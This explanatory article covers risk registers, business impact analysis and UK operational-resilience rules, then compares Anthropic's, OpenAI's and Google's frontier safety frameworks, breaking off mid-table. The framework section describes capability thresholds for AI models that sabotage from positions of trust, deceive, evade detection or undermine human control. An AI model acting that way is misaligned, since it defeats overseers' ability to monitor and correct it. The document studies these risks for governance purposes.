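# Business continuity, impact analysis and risk registers at frontier AI developers

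## What are risk registers, business continuity and frontier safety frameworks?

A risk register is a regularly updated list of events that could harm an organisation. Each entry records the event's cause, consequence and rating, the safeguards against it, and the person responsible for it. Business continuity is an organisation's ability to keep its essential functions running during a disruption, or to restore them in time. People also use the term for the planning behind that ability. Frontier safety frameworks, which are much newer, are policies on catastrophic risk from AI published by frontier developers. These are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

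A frontier developer has a use for all three because it is also an ordinary company with offices, computers and customers. Its risk register and continuity plans should cover the chance that a flood will shut down a data centre, and its frontier safety framework should cover the chance that one of its models will help someone build a biological weapon.

### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the standard terms come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect can be good or bad, so a register may list opportunities too. Risk is also relative to somebody's objectives, and ISO defines a consequence as an outcome of an event that affects those objectives. Harm to strangers therefore enters a company's risk assessment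 only if avoiding it is one of the company's objectives. The companion vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), loosens this limit slightly by tying objectives to the needs of "interested parties", who include anyone a decision can affect.

Likelihood is the chance of something happening. ISO deliberately defines it broadly, so a risk manager may base it on measurement or judgement and express it in words or numbers. Probability is stricter and must be a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). "Unlikely" and "0.02" are both likelihoods, but only "0.02" is a probability. Most registers use "impact" to mean the size of the consequence.

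ISO's vocabulary describes the level of a risk as a combination of consequence and likelihood, and leaves open how to combine them. The usual answer is to multiply. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the formula in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025): the total loss if the event happens, times the probability that it will happen. When the loss is a sum of money, the product is the expected loss. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a flood in its data centre at 2%, and the resulting loss at $40 million:

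expected loss = 0.02 × $40 million = $800,000 a year

This figure is an average over many hypothetical years. In any actual year, floods cost the company either nothing or about $40 million.

A safeguard, which ISO calls a control, is a measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. If the company rents standby computers at a second site, and these would cut the loss from a flood to $5 million, the residual expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect" and that residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified. The $100,000 figure holds only if the standby computers start when the company needs them and the planners have not overlooked, say, a power line that serves both sites.

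### One row of a register

NIST's template for a cybersecurity risk register has twelve columns. Under its guidance, the risk description must run from cause to effect. For example, a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre and damages the file servers, and the business loses revenue. An entry such as "I'm worried about floods" is not usable because nobody can analyse it. The row below turns the hurricane scenario into a full entry, with illustrative figures, for a fictional company that grades likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

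| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | No. 14: loss of the main data centre |
| Cause | A hurricane drives a storm surge into the ground floor |
| Consequence | Water ruins the file servers; customers cannot place orders; revenue stops |
| Likelihood grade | 2, "unlikely" (1% to 5% a year) |
| Impact grade | 4, "major" ($10 million to $50 million) |
| Score | 2 × 4 = 8, out of a possible 25 |
| Safeguards in place | Flood barriers; nightly copies of all data to a site inland |
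| Planned response | Mitigate: rent standby computers at the inland site, for $300,000 a year |
| Residual score | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Status and next review | Open; 31 March 2027 |

The first score already accounts for the barriers and the nightly copies. NIST calls this the current risk and distinguishes it from inherent risk, the level that would exist if the company had done nothing. The residual score is a forecast of the risk that will remain once the rented computers are in place. Grades considerably compress the underlying quantities. In this example, the expected loss falls by seven eighths, from $800,000 to $100,000, while the score falls by a quarter.

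A risk owner, as ISO uses the term, is accountable for a risk and has the authority to manage it. A head of infrastructure who is accountable for flood risk but cannot approve the rent on standby computers is therefore not its owner. The review date matters because the other fields become outdated. NIST keeps the date of the next assessment and the assumptions behind the grades in a longer companion record so that the register stays short enough to read.

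"Mitigate" is one of four responses that NIST lists for harmful risks. An organisation can also accept a risk, transfer part of it to someone else (usually an insurer), or avoid it by giving up the activity. NIST's sample register shows how scores guide the choice, with likelihood and impact each rated from 0 to 1. The theft of a computer from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, which multiply to 0.075, so the organisation accepts the risk and spends nothing on it. A ransomware attack on the financial systems is rated 0.9 on both scales, so the organisation puts it at the top of the list and allocates $3.7 million to it.

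Registers sort risks this way largely because money and attention are limited, and managers start with the risks at the top. In a large organisation, the scores also determine which risks reach the leadership, since each unit's register feeds into a combined one, from which senior staff draw a short list of the most significant risks. NIST allows an organisation to set a minimum level of exposure and says it can leave risks below that level out of the register.

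### Business continuity

ISACA's *An Introduction to ICT Continuity Based on BS 25777* (2011), an article from a professional association for IT governance, traces business continuity to the early 1970s, when companies started planning how to recover their information systems after a disaster. According to James's *An abbreviated history of business resilience management before COVID-19* (2023), the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency required banks to have formal recovery plans from the early 1980s. By the middle of that decade, continuity had become a separate concept with a wider scope, because restoring computers does little for a business whose staff have nowhere to work or whose paper records have burned. The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed the need for this wider scope, as firms lost buildings, suppliers and telephone lines along with their systems. A British standard,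 BS 25999, followed in 2006, and then an international one, ISO 22301. Its first edition, ISO's *Societal security* (2012), was replaced by a second in 2019, and by mid-2026 an ISO committee was reviewing the draft of a third, ISO's *Security and resilience*.

The 2019 edition defines business continuity as the capability to continue delivering products and services "within acceptable time frames at predefined capacity during a disruption", as quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Business continuity* entry. The definition includes a time and a capacity but no probability, which reflects how continuity planners work. Someone filling in a risk register starts with an event and asks how likely it is and how bad it would be. A continuity planner starts with a function, such as taking orders, and asks what it needs in order to run and how long it can stop before the harm becomes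 unacceptable. Planners answer these questions with a business impact analysis. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response*, describe this as working out what must go right before considering what might go wrong, and add that its purpose does not include estimating probabilities.

The fictional company's planner therefore first considers how many hours customers will tolerate the website being down. The answer is much the same whether a flood, a fire or a botched software update causes the outage. The planner considers causes and their likelihoods later, when the company decides which protections to buy. Continuity planning and risk management therefore work together. Herbane (2018), in *A Business Continuity Perspective on Organisational Resilience*, notes that people sometimes treat continuity management as a substitute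 for risk management, and argues that the principles of risk management are central to continuity management. Quinn and colleagues likewise want the results of an impact analysis to feed into the risk register.

Business continuity practice developed to deal with interruptions. Frontier developers have written a different kind of document, the frontier safety framework, because much of their concern is about AI systems that keep running and harm people outside the company.

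### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The research organisation METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework a few months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

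Most frameworks have an if-then structure. The developer describes a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, and tests whether its models have reached it. If a model has, the developer must strengthen its protections before going further, for example by guarding the model against theft or blocking dangerous requests. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain such thresholds, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt a release.

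Frontier safety frameworks mainly cover three groups of harm. The first is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the second is cyberattacks, particularly on critical infrastructure. The third is harm that AI systems might cause with little human direction, either by automating AI research so that progress outruns oversight or by acting against the intentions of the people in charge. Coverage of other harms varies between developers. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation, while Cohere's and NVIDIA's include unlawful discrimination, which is serious but not on the scale of a pandemic.

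The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* explains how the Forum's members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, choose which risks to include in their frameworks. The Forum is an industry body, so this is the developers' own account. A risk qualifies if AI adds to the danger that existing tools already pose, the harm could be severe and widespread (severe harm to many people, or damage in the tens of billions of dollars), there is a credible path to that harm, and it could happen quickly or be impossible to undo. The Forum holds that even an unlikely event should be included if it could be catastrophic. The organisation with the fictional data centre might drop such an event from its register for scoring too low.

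According to the Forum, many developers also have broader risk management policies for less extreme risks. Developers mostly do not publish their internal registers, so outsiders generally cannot see whether the risk of a model assisting a biological attack has an entry with two grades and a score, or who owns that risk. They have to rely on the published frameworks, the test results released with new models and, in Anthropic's case, Risk Reports, its periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risk that its models pose.

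### Where the score is weakest

A register sorts risks by a score, and the score is least reliable for the most harmful risks. A company that loses a few laptops every year can estimate next year's losses from past ones. Floods are rarer, but coastal cities have long records of them. Nuclear engineers can often build estimates from the past failure rates of components. Frontier developers have no comparable history. The Forum reports that their risk estimates are mostly qualitative, and that any numbers often come from consulting experts.

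Multiplying probability by loss carries that uncertainty into the result. If engineers disagree about whether the yearly chance of the flood is 1% or 3%, the expected loss is between $400,000 and $1.2 million a year, and the company can plan sensibly with either figure. Suppose instead that two experts estimate the yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people. If one says 1 in 100,000 and the other says 1 in 1,000, the expected toll is either 10 or 1,000 deaths a year. The lower figure would place the attack among ordinary industrial hazards and the higher one far above them, and there is no record of past attacks to help choose between them.

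## How does a business impact analysis work?

A business impact analysis estimates how harm grows as a stoppage continues. It leaves probability aside, so analysts avoid, at this stage, the kind of disagreement that can change an expected loss a hundredfold. ISO 22301 defines the method as analysing the "impact over time" of a disruption, as quoted in ERA's *Business impact analysis*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency. An early 2019 draft, which accompanies SIST (2020), the Slovenian edition of the standard, did not include the words "over time".

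ISO 22301 sets out what a business impact analysis must deliver. The Art of Service's *ISO 22301:2019 8.2.2*, a paraphrase of the relevant clause, lists the steps in order. Planners choose the types of impact that matter, identify the activities behind each product or service, and assess how the harm from stopping them grows over time. They then decide when the harm would become unacceptable, set recovery times that fall before that point, and identify what the activities depend on. A separate ISO guide, ISO/TS 22317, explains how to do this. NIST's 2010 *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* adapts the method to US government computer systems.

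A fictional company that authorises card payments for 3,000 shops will serve as the example here. All its figures are invented.

### Choosing functions and types of harm

Under ISO's guidelines, senior managers first rank the organisation's products and services, because they set its objectives, have the broadest view of it, and can decide in exceptional circumstances to break a contract for the sake of something more important. The owner of each activity then supplies the detail, and the leader of the analysis checks that the answers are consistent. Consistency is hard to achieve because few department heads will want to call their own work dispensable, and ISO notes that some people commonly overstate what they need while others understate it.

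The payment company sells two services, card payments and monthly sales reports, and its managers give priority to card payments. The activities that deliver that service include authorising payments, screening them for fraud, paying shops their takings and answering the shops' calls.

Next, the company decides which kinds of harm to assess. ISO suggests eight, including financial loss, harm to health and safety, legal trouble and damage to reputation, and lets organisations merge them. Lost customers and a regulator's warning have no common unit, so ISO offers two ways to compare them. One is a grid that describes each type of harm at levels from 0 to 5. In ISO's sample grid, level 1 on the regulatory row is slight interest from the regulator, level 4 is a suspended licence and level 5 is the failure of the business. The other, simpler way is to set one threshold for each type, beyond which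 the harm is unacceptable.

The payment company sets its financial threshold at a loss of $10 million because it has $10 million in reserves. Its other thresholds are the permanent loss of 5% of its shops and the suspension of its licence.

### Turning harm into deadlines

The manager responsible for authorising payments now estimates the harm that stoppages of four different lengths would cause. ISO tells analysts to assume that a disruption begins at the worst possible moment, so the manager assumes that each stoppage begins on the last Saturday before Christmas.

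| Time since payments stopped | Total loss so far | Shops lost for good | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100,000 | None | None |
| 4 hours | $600,000 | Under 1% | Asks for a report |
| 24 hours | $10 million | 5% | Sends inspectors |
| 72 hours | $45 million | 30% | Suspends the licence |

The losses accelerate. Between the first hour and the fourth, the company loses about $170,000 an hour, mostly in fees. Over the next twenty hours it loses $470,000 an hour, as penalty clauses take effect and shops sign up with competitors. After that it loses more than $700,000 an hour.

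The maximum tolerable period of disruption is the time after which the harm becomes unacceptable, and reaching any one threshold is enough to set it. Here the company reaches two of its three thresholds at 24 hours, so its maximum tolerable period is 24 hours. *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025), by the certification body ISOQAR, also calls this period the "maximum acceptable outage", and NIST calls it the "maximum tolerable downtime".

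The precision of the answer depends on how closely spaced the times in the table are. If the manager had estimated a loss of $14 million at 24 hours, the company would have crossed its $10 million limit earlier, at about 18 hours assuming the losses built up steadily. It would then also need estimates for 12 and 18 hours.

The recovery time objective is the target time for restoring the function, and it has to leave room inside the tolerable period. NIST explains that once a system is running again, staff still need time to process the work it missed. Suppose the payment company needs 6 hours to clear its backlog. The constraint is then:

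recovery time + 6 hours ≤ 24 hours

The latest acceptable recovery time is 18 hours. The company sets its objective at 8, which leaves 10 hours for problems such as a fault that nobody notices at first or a failed repair. ISO's guidelines rule out only an objective longer than the tolerable period, so a plan with no margin could still meet them.

The company's target also includes a minimum capacity and a recovery point objective. It sets the minimum capacity at 60% of its normal volume of payments, because a partial service after 8 hours is more useful to shops than a full one after 20. The recovery point objective is the amount of recent data that the company can accept losing. If it copied its payment records only at midnight, a failure at 6 p.m. could erase eighteen hours of sales records, even if the service came back quickly. It therefore sets this objective at five minutes.

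Faster recovery costs more. NIST contrasts cheap tape backups with expensive mirrored systems, and advises planners to plot the cost of downtime and the cost of recovery and choose the point where the curves cross. This is a rough way to find the best recovery time, because total cost is lowest where one more hour of downtime would cost as much as it saves in recovery spending, and the curves need not cross there. The company also pays for a mirrored system every year but suffers downtime only when something fails.

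Suppose a standby system would cut a stoppage from 24 hours to 8 and cost $1 million a year. If losses build up steadily between the fourth hour and the twenty-fourth, an 8-hour stoppage costs about $2.5 million, so the system saves $7.5 million per stoppage. On money alone, it is worth buying only if the company expects such a stoppage more than once every seven and a half years. The planners could set the 24-hour limit without estimating how likely a stoppage is, but they need that estimate to decide how much to spend on recovering well before the limit.

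### Finding the dependency that breaks the plan

Next, the company lists the resources its priority activities need. ISO's categories include people, data, buildings, equipment, computer systems, transport, money and suppliers. For each resource, planners record how much the activity needs and how soon. An activity may need less than usual at first because it restarts at reduced capacity, or more because it has a backlog to clear.

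The payment company cannot process any payment without approval from its fraud-screening supplier. The supplier has agreed by contract to recover from an outage within 12 hours, and the company's engineers can restore its systems in 8. If a single event takes down both firms and the supplier needs the full 12 hours, the company will miss its 8-hour objective even though both firms recovered on schedule.

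How serious this is depends on whether the two recoveries can run side by side. If they can, payments resume at hour 12, staff clear the backlog by hour 18, and the company stays inside its tolerable period with 6 hours to spare. But suppose the engineers cannot begin until the supplier is back, because their systems need encryption keys that the supplier holds. The delays then add up:

12 + 8 + 6 = 26 hours

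The company now exceeds its 24-hour limit. It can pay the supplier for faster recovery, hire a second supplier, or let payments under $50 through unscreened for a few hours and accept some fraud. If it gets its own copy of the keys, it could also relax the objective to 12 hours. Leaving the 8-hour figure in the plan would mislead anyone relying on the plan during an outage.

Once every activity has a recovery time objective, planners sort the list from shortest to longest, and senior managers approve a set of priority activities. ISO acknowledges that limiting the set saves work but may leave the remaining activities with no recovery arrangements. Activities that affect many people don't always come first. In NIST's sample analysis, an organisation can go 72 hours without processing invoices, even though this affects more than 1,000 staff. It can go only 30 hours without preparing a report,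 because the media would then start to voice concerns.

Dependencies also affect the ranking, since a system inherits the priority of whatever relies on it. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a network router, which matters greatly if a company's main sales website cannot run without it. Sometimes an outside authority has already set the recovery deadline. US federal agencies, for example, must be able to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and sustain them from another site for up to 30 days, according to NIST.

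### When causes enter the analysis

Nobody at the payment company has yet considered why payments might stop. The harm depends mainly on how long the stoppage lasts, as with the website in the flood example. Any list of causes will also be incomplete, but a plan for running without the main data centre can work even after an event that nobody foresaw. Protiviti's *Guide to Business Continuity & Resilience* accordingly describes response plans as typically "scenario agnostic".

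The separation is not perfect. Ransomware can corrupt the backup copies that a recovery plan relies on, and a regional flood can disable both the main site and the standby site. The cause can also change the harm, since customers may forgive an outage that hits every company in the city more readily than one caused by a careless software update.

The organisation therefore considers causes at the next stage, the risk assessment. ISOQAR explains that the impact analysis identifies the priority activities and their dependencies so that the risk assessment can cover them. ISO 22301 does not require this order, but an organisation has to choose its priority activities before it can assess the threats to them. The payment company now considers what could disable its data centre or its fraud-screening supplier for more than a few hours, and how likely each event is. It can postpone assessing threats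 to the monthly sales reports for another year.

The results help the company choose between preventing a stoppage and preparing to recover from one. NIST prefers prevention where it is feasible and affordable, and makes it the next step after the impact analysis in its seven-step process. Its examples of preventive measures include backup generators, fire suppression, spare air-conditioning capacity and water sensors in the computer room.

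### What the analysis adds to a risk register

Quinn and colleagues (NIST IR 8286D) ask organisations to keep the results of the impact analysis in a separate register. This register records, for each asset, who owns it, what relies on it, and what it contributes to the organisation's mission, finances and reputation. Risk managers then use these entries to fill in part of the risk register and part of the longer detail record that accompanies it.

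| Field | What the impact analysis supplies | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk description | The asset, its value and the consequences of losing it | Fraud screening fails, so no card payments go through |
| Impact | The size of the harm | $10 million after 24 hours |
| Primary adverse impact (detail record) | The direct harm | Lost fees and contract penalties |
| Secondary adverse impact (detail record) | The harm that follows from it | Shops leave; the regulator sends inspectors |

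A complete risk description also names a threat and the weakness that lets it cause harm, both of which come from studying threats. The likelihood field stays empty until risk analysts make an estimate. When an organisation combines its registers, its leaders can also see whether earlier impact estimates were accurate and correct them in the next round.

Quinn and colleagues, like ISO, tell analysts to assume the worst case, such as an online shop failing on its busiest day of the year. This is prudent for setting a deadline, but it distorts the expected loss if analysts carry the impact figure from one document to the other. Suppose a day-long stoppage costs the payment company $10 million just before Christmas and $3 million in an ordinary week, and the company expects one every ten years, equally likely at any time of year. Multiplying 0.1 by $10 million gives $1 million a year, about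 three times the real expected loss. An analyst who uses the worst-case impact must multiply it by the likelihood of a stoppage at that worst moment.

Quinn and colleagues also extend the method beyond stoppages. Criminals who encrypt a company's records often threaten to publish them too, and an analysis of downtime alone misses the harm from publication. The extended analysis rates both an asset's criticality (the harm if it becomes unavailable) and its sensitivity (the harm if someone discloses or alters what it holds). It also covers partial failures, in which a system keeps running but works poorly.

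This extension changes which time limit the company needs. When card payments stop, harm grows until the company restarts them, and a recovery time objective limits that delay. It is of no use when a payment system keeps running but sends money to the wrong accounts, because harm then grows until somebody stops the system. For that kind of fault, the company needs a limit on how long it can run before staff detect it and shut the system down.

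### Impact tolerance and harm to other people

ISO's guidelines define impact as a disruption's effect on the organisation. The types of impact they suggest include health, safety and the environment, but most of their examples are harms to the organisation from other people's reactions, such as customers leaving, partners becoming less willing to cooperate and regulators imposing penalties. If an outage at a payment company leaves a shopper unable to pay for medicine, the company's analysis might record only a complaint.

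The UK's financial regulators count that harm directly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees markets and the treatment of customers. In March 2021 they published matching policies, the PRA's *Operational resilience* (SS1/21) and the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (PS21/3). Firms must identify their important business services, meaning services to people outside the firm, and set an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption to that service the firm may accept. They must express the tolerance as a length of time and can add other measures, such as a number of failed transactions.

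The FCA and the PRA define the limit of tolerable disruption differently. For the FCA, the limit is the point at which further disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system or orderly markets. Intolerable harm is harm that people cannot easily recover from, for example because the firm cannot put their finances right afterwards, and it does not include inconvenience. The PRA is concerned with the firm's safety and soundness, financial stability and, for insurers, the protection of policyholders. A bank regulated by both may therefore need two tolerances for the same service.

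Firms assume that the disruption has already happened and do not consider how likely it is, as in an impact analysis. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022 and gave firms until 31 March 2025 to become able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms have to test whether they can do so.

The difference could change the payment company's recovery plan. Its 24-hour limit reflects its own reserves and customer base. Suppose it now looks at everyone who relies on the service and concludes that by hour 10 some people without cash will be going without food or medicine. Running the two recoveries side by side was enough to meet the 24-hour limit, but the fraud-screening supplier alone still needs 12 hours. To meet a 10-hour tolerance, the company would have to replace the supplier, speed it up or find a way to work without it.

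Firms set these tolerances themselves, and a firm that fears a breach has reason to choose a long one. Supervisors can challenge the figure, but their judgement of when harm becomes intolerable is no more exact than the firm's. A similar approach may spread beyond finance. Resilience First (2026) reports that a draft revision of ISO 22316, the international guidelines on organisational resilience, defines essential outcomes with targets and thresholds and calls for stress tests.

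### Should planners drop the impact analysis?

Some continuity professionals would abandon the method. David Lindstedt and Mark Armour, two American practitioners, launched a movement called Adaptive Business Continuity in the mid-2010s and argued for it in *Adaptive Business Continuity* (2017). One of its principles is to omit both the risk assessment and the business impact analysis.

They object that a risk assessment can lead an organisation to prepare for the threats on its list and then suffer one that was not on it. They would prepare for effects, such as the loss of a building, staff or a computer system, whatever the cause. Conventional planners mostly agree about preparing for effects, but think a study of threats is still useful for deciding what to prevent.

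Lindstedt and Armour object to the impact analysis itself. They argue that senior managers already know which services matter most, so they learn little from months of questionnaires. The right order of recovery also depends on circumstances that nobody can know in advance, including the time of year, which staff are available and what the disaster has left intact. A recovery time objective set beforehand may therefore be neither achievable nor appropriate when a disaster happens. They would treat time as a constraint on recovery, not a target, and would spend the effort on building the ability to recover and improving it through repeated exercises.

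Defenders reply that managers have to buy standby systems and sign supplier contracts long before a disaster, and cannot do so sensibly without some idea of how soon they will need each function. They blame the months of questionnaires on bad analyses, not on the method. Dropping the analysis is also difficult in practice, because ISO 22301 requires one for certification and a UK bank has to set impact tolerances whether or not it does one.

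The conventional guidance offers some support for both sides. ISO notes that people overstate and understate their needs, which supports the complaint that the figures are unreliable. Protiviti observes that every disruptive event has its own "signature", which counts against a fixed order of recovery. Quinn and colleagues, however, argue that consistency usually matters more than precision, since rough figures can still show which losses are worse and analysts can refine them later.

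There is little evidence on whether impact analyses improve recovery. A convincing study would compare how similar organisations, with and without an analysis, recovered from similar disruptions. This is difficult because serious disruptions are rare and varied. Organisations that carry out careful analyses also tend to spend more on backups and training, so a faster recovery would not show which of these had helped. Protiviti, which sells continuity advice, recommends comparing the harm an organisation suffered in a real disruption, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, with the tolerance it had set beforehand. This can expose a bad estimate, but it cannot show that making the estimate sped up the recovery.

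The critics' arguments are stronger against detailed rankings and exact recovery times than against setting a rough outer limit and mapping dependencies. The payment company made its most useful discovery, the supplier's 12-hour recovery time, by reading a contract, which did not require a table of losses. But whether 12 hours is too long depends on the company's limit, and the company needed some estimate of how the harm would grow to know whether that limit was nearer to 10 hours or to 100. A short analysis would have found the same fault, and ISO's guidelines allow one because they prescribe no single process.

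## What do frontier AI developers record about catastrophic risk?

Frontier developers record catastrophic risk in two kinds of public document. A frontier safety framework sets standing rules for all of a company's models, and a report applies those rules to particular models. Together they hold some of the same information as a risk register and an impact analysis, though neither has the columns of the first or the timetable of the second.

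This section compares three developers' frameworks as they stood in early December 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July, as the newest. Google's framework is version 3.1, from April, which was still the latest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, and the Frontier Governance Framework, added in May 2026 to meet new laws.

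### Anthropic's policy and its Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with the most severe harms that AI could cause, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money. The policy describes four capability thresholds, which a model crosses if it can do one of the following:

- significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons
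- replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19
- carry out sabotage, from a position of trust and wide access, that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, starting with AI research

Only the research threshold has detailed numerical tests. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic revised this threshold in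 April and again in July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to apply.

Anthropic lists its own planned safeguards beside each threshold, along with a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry. For known weapons, its plans include filters that block dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. For the industry, it recommends a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Anthropic does not say how large an increase in likelihood would be significant.

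Anthropic records its risk assessment in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report has to explain how the company chose which threats to assess, give evidence of its models' capabilities and behavior, and describe the safeguards and how well they work. It must then assess the residual risk for each threat. The report ends with an overall assessment, an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and plans for further monitoring.

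Anthropic must also review changes to its safeguards since the previous report and any safety goals it missed. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and defends its own models partly by arguing that they add little to that risk, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Internal experts draft the report, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and decide what it means for the company's plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

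When Anthropic introduced its risk reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The policy does not require numbers, however, and the headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) give likelihoods in words such as "very unlikely".

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. The framework addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

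In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model in the Critical category for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

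OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under this framework but not as severe harm under the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ.

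The newer framework covers four kinds of risk and sorts models into three tiers for all but one of them.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help that is publicly available, or technical help with known methods | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks, but less well than experts; deceives only when heavily prompted |
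| 2 | Lets small groups scale up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of one unaided | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

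The fourth risk is harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. It has no tiers because OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the three risks in the table, but its framework contains no probability scale and no estimates. OpenAI's rule for accepting risk is that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the framework does not define those levels or specify which tier is too high.

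OpenAI's rules on evidence are more specific. It treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompting may draw out more. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as having done so. When it accepts a risk, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. These conditions correspond to the assumptions that NIST tells risk managers to keep in the longer record that supports a risk register.

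### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses terms similar to those in a risk register. Google first assesses inherent risk (the risk without safeguards), then applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It has five of these levels, one each for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and two for AI research. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next assessment.

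Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". One covers weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. A researcher at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, argues in *Google DeepMind’s Framework v3.1* that adding an earlier level is good practice. But Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm, which is the only difference between the new weapons level and the higher one.

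Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches no threshold. If it reaches one, safeguards must reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, which Google again does not define. In judging this, the company can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' models can already do. Google also considers the downsides of safeguards. For cyberattacks, it reasons that stronger protection against theft than it recommends would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile.

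Google records the results for each new model in a separate report. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for weapons.

All three companies try to measure how much a model adds to a danger, so the result depends on the baseline. OpenAI's tier for models that help novices make weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline matters because small increases build up. If each of five successive models raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, the total increase would be about 61%, since 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. Google's baseline captures that total, but its rule for accepting risk partly undoes this by letting staff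 discount a model's risk when rival models are equally capable and less protected.

### Comparison with a register and an impact analysis

The first three answer columns below describe what each company commits to record, mostly in its framework. "Implied" means a reader can infer something about the field, but the company does not treat it as a separate item. The scenario, likelihood, owner, acceptance rule and review trigger belong in a risk register. Time to intolerable harm and dependencies come from an impact analysis. Impact and safeguards belong in both.

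| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Present: threat models in each Risk Report | Present: four risk categories, with example abilities | Present: scenarios underlie each capability level |
| Likelihood | Partly present: words, with no set scale | Partly present: OpenAI estimates it but gives no scale | Implied: one factor in residual risk |
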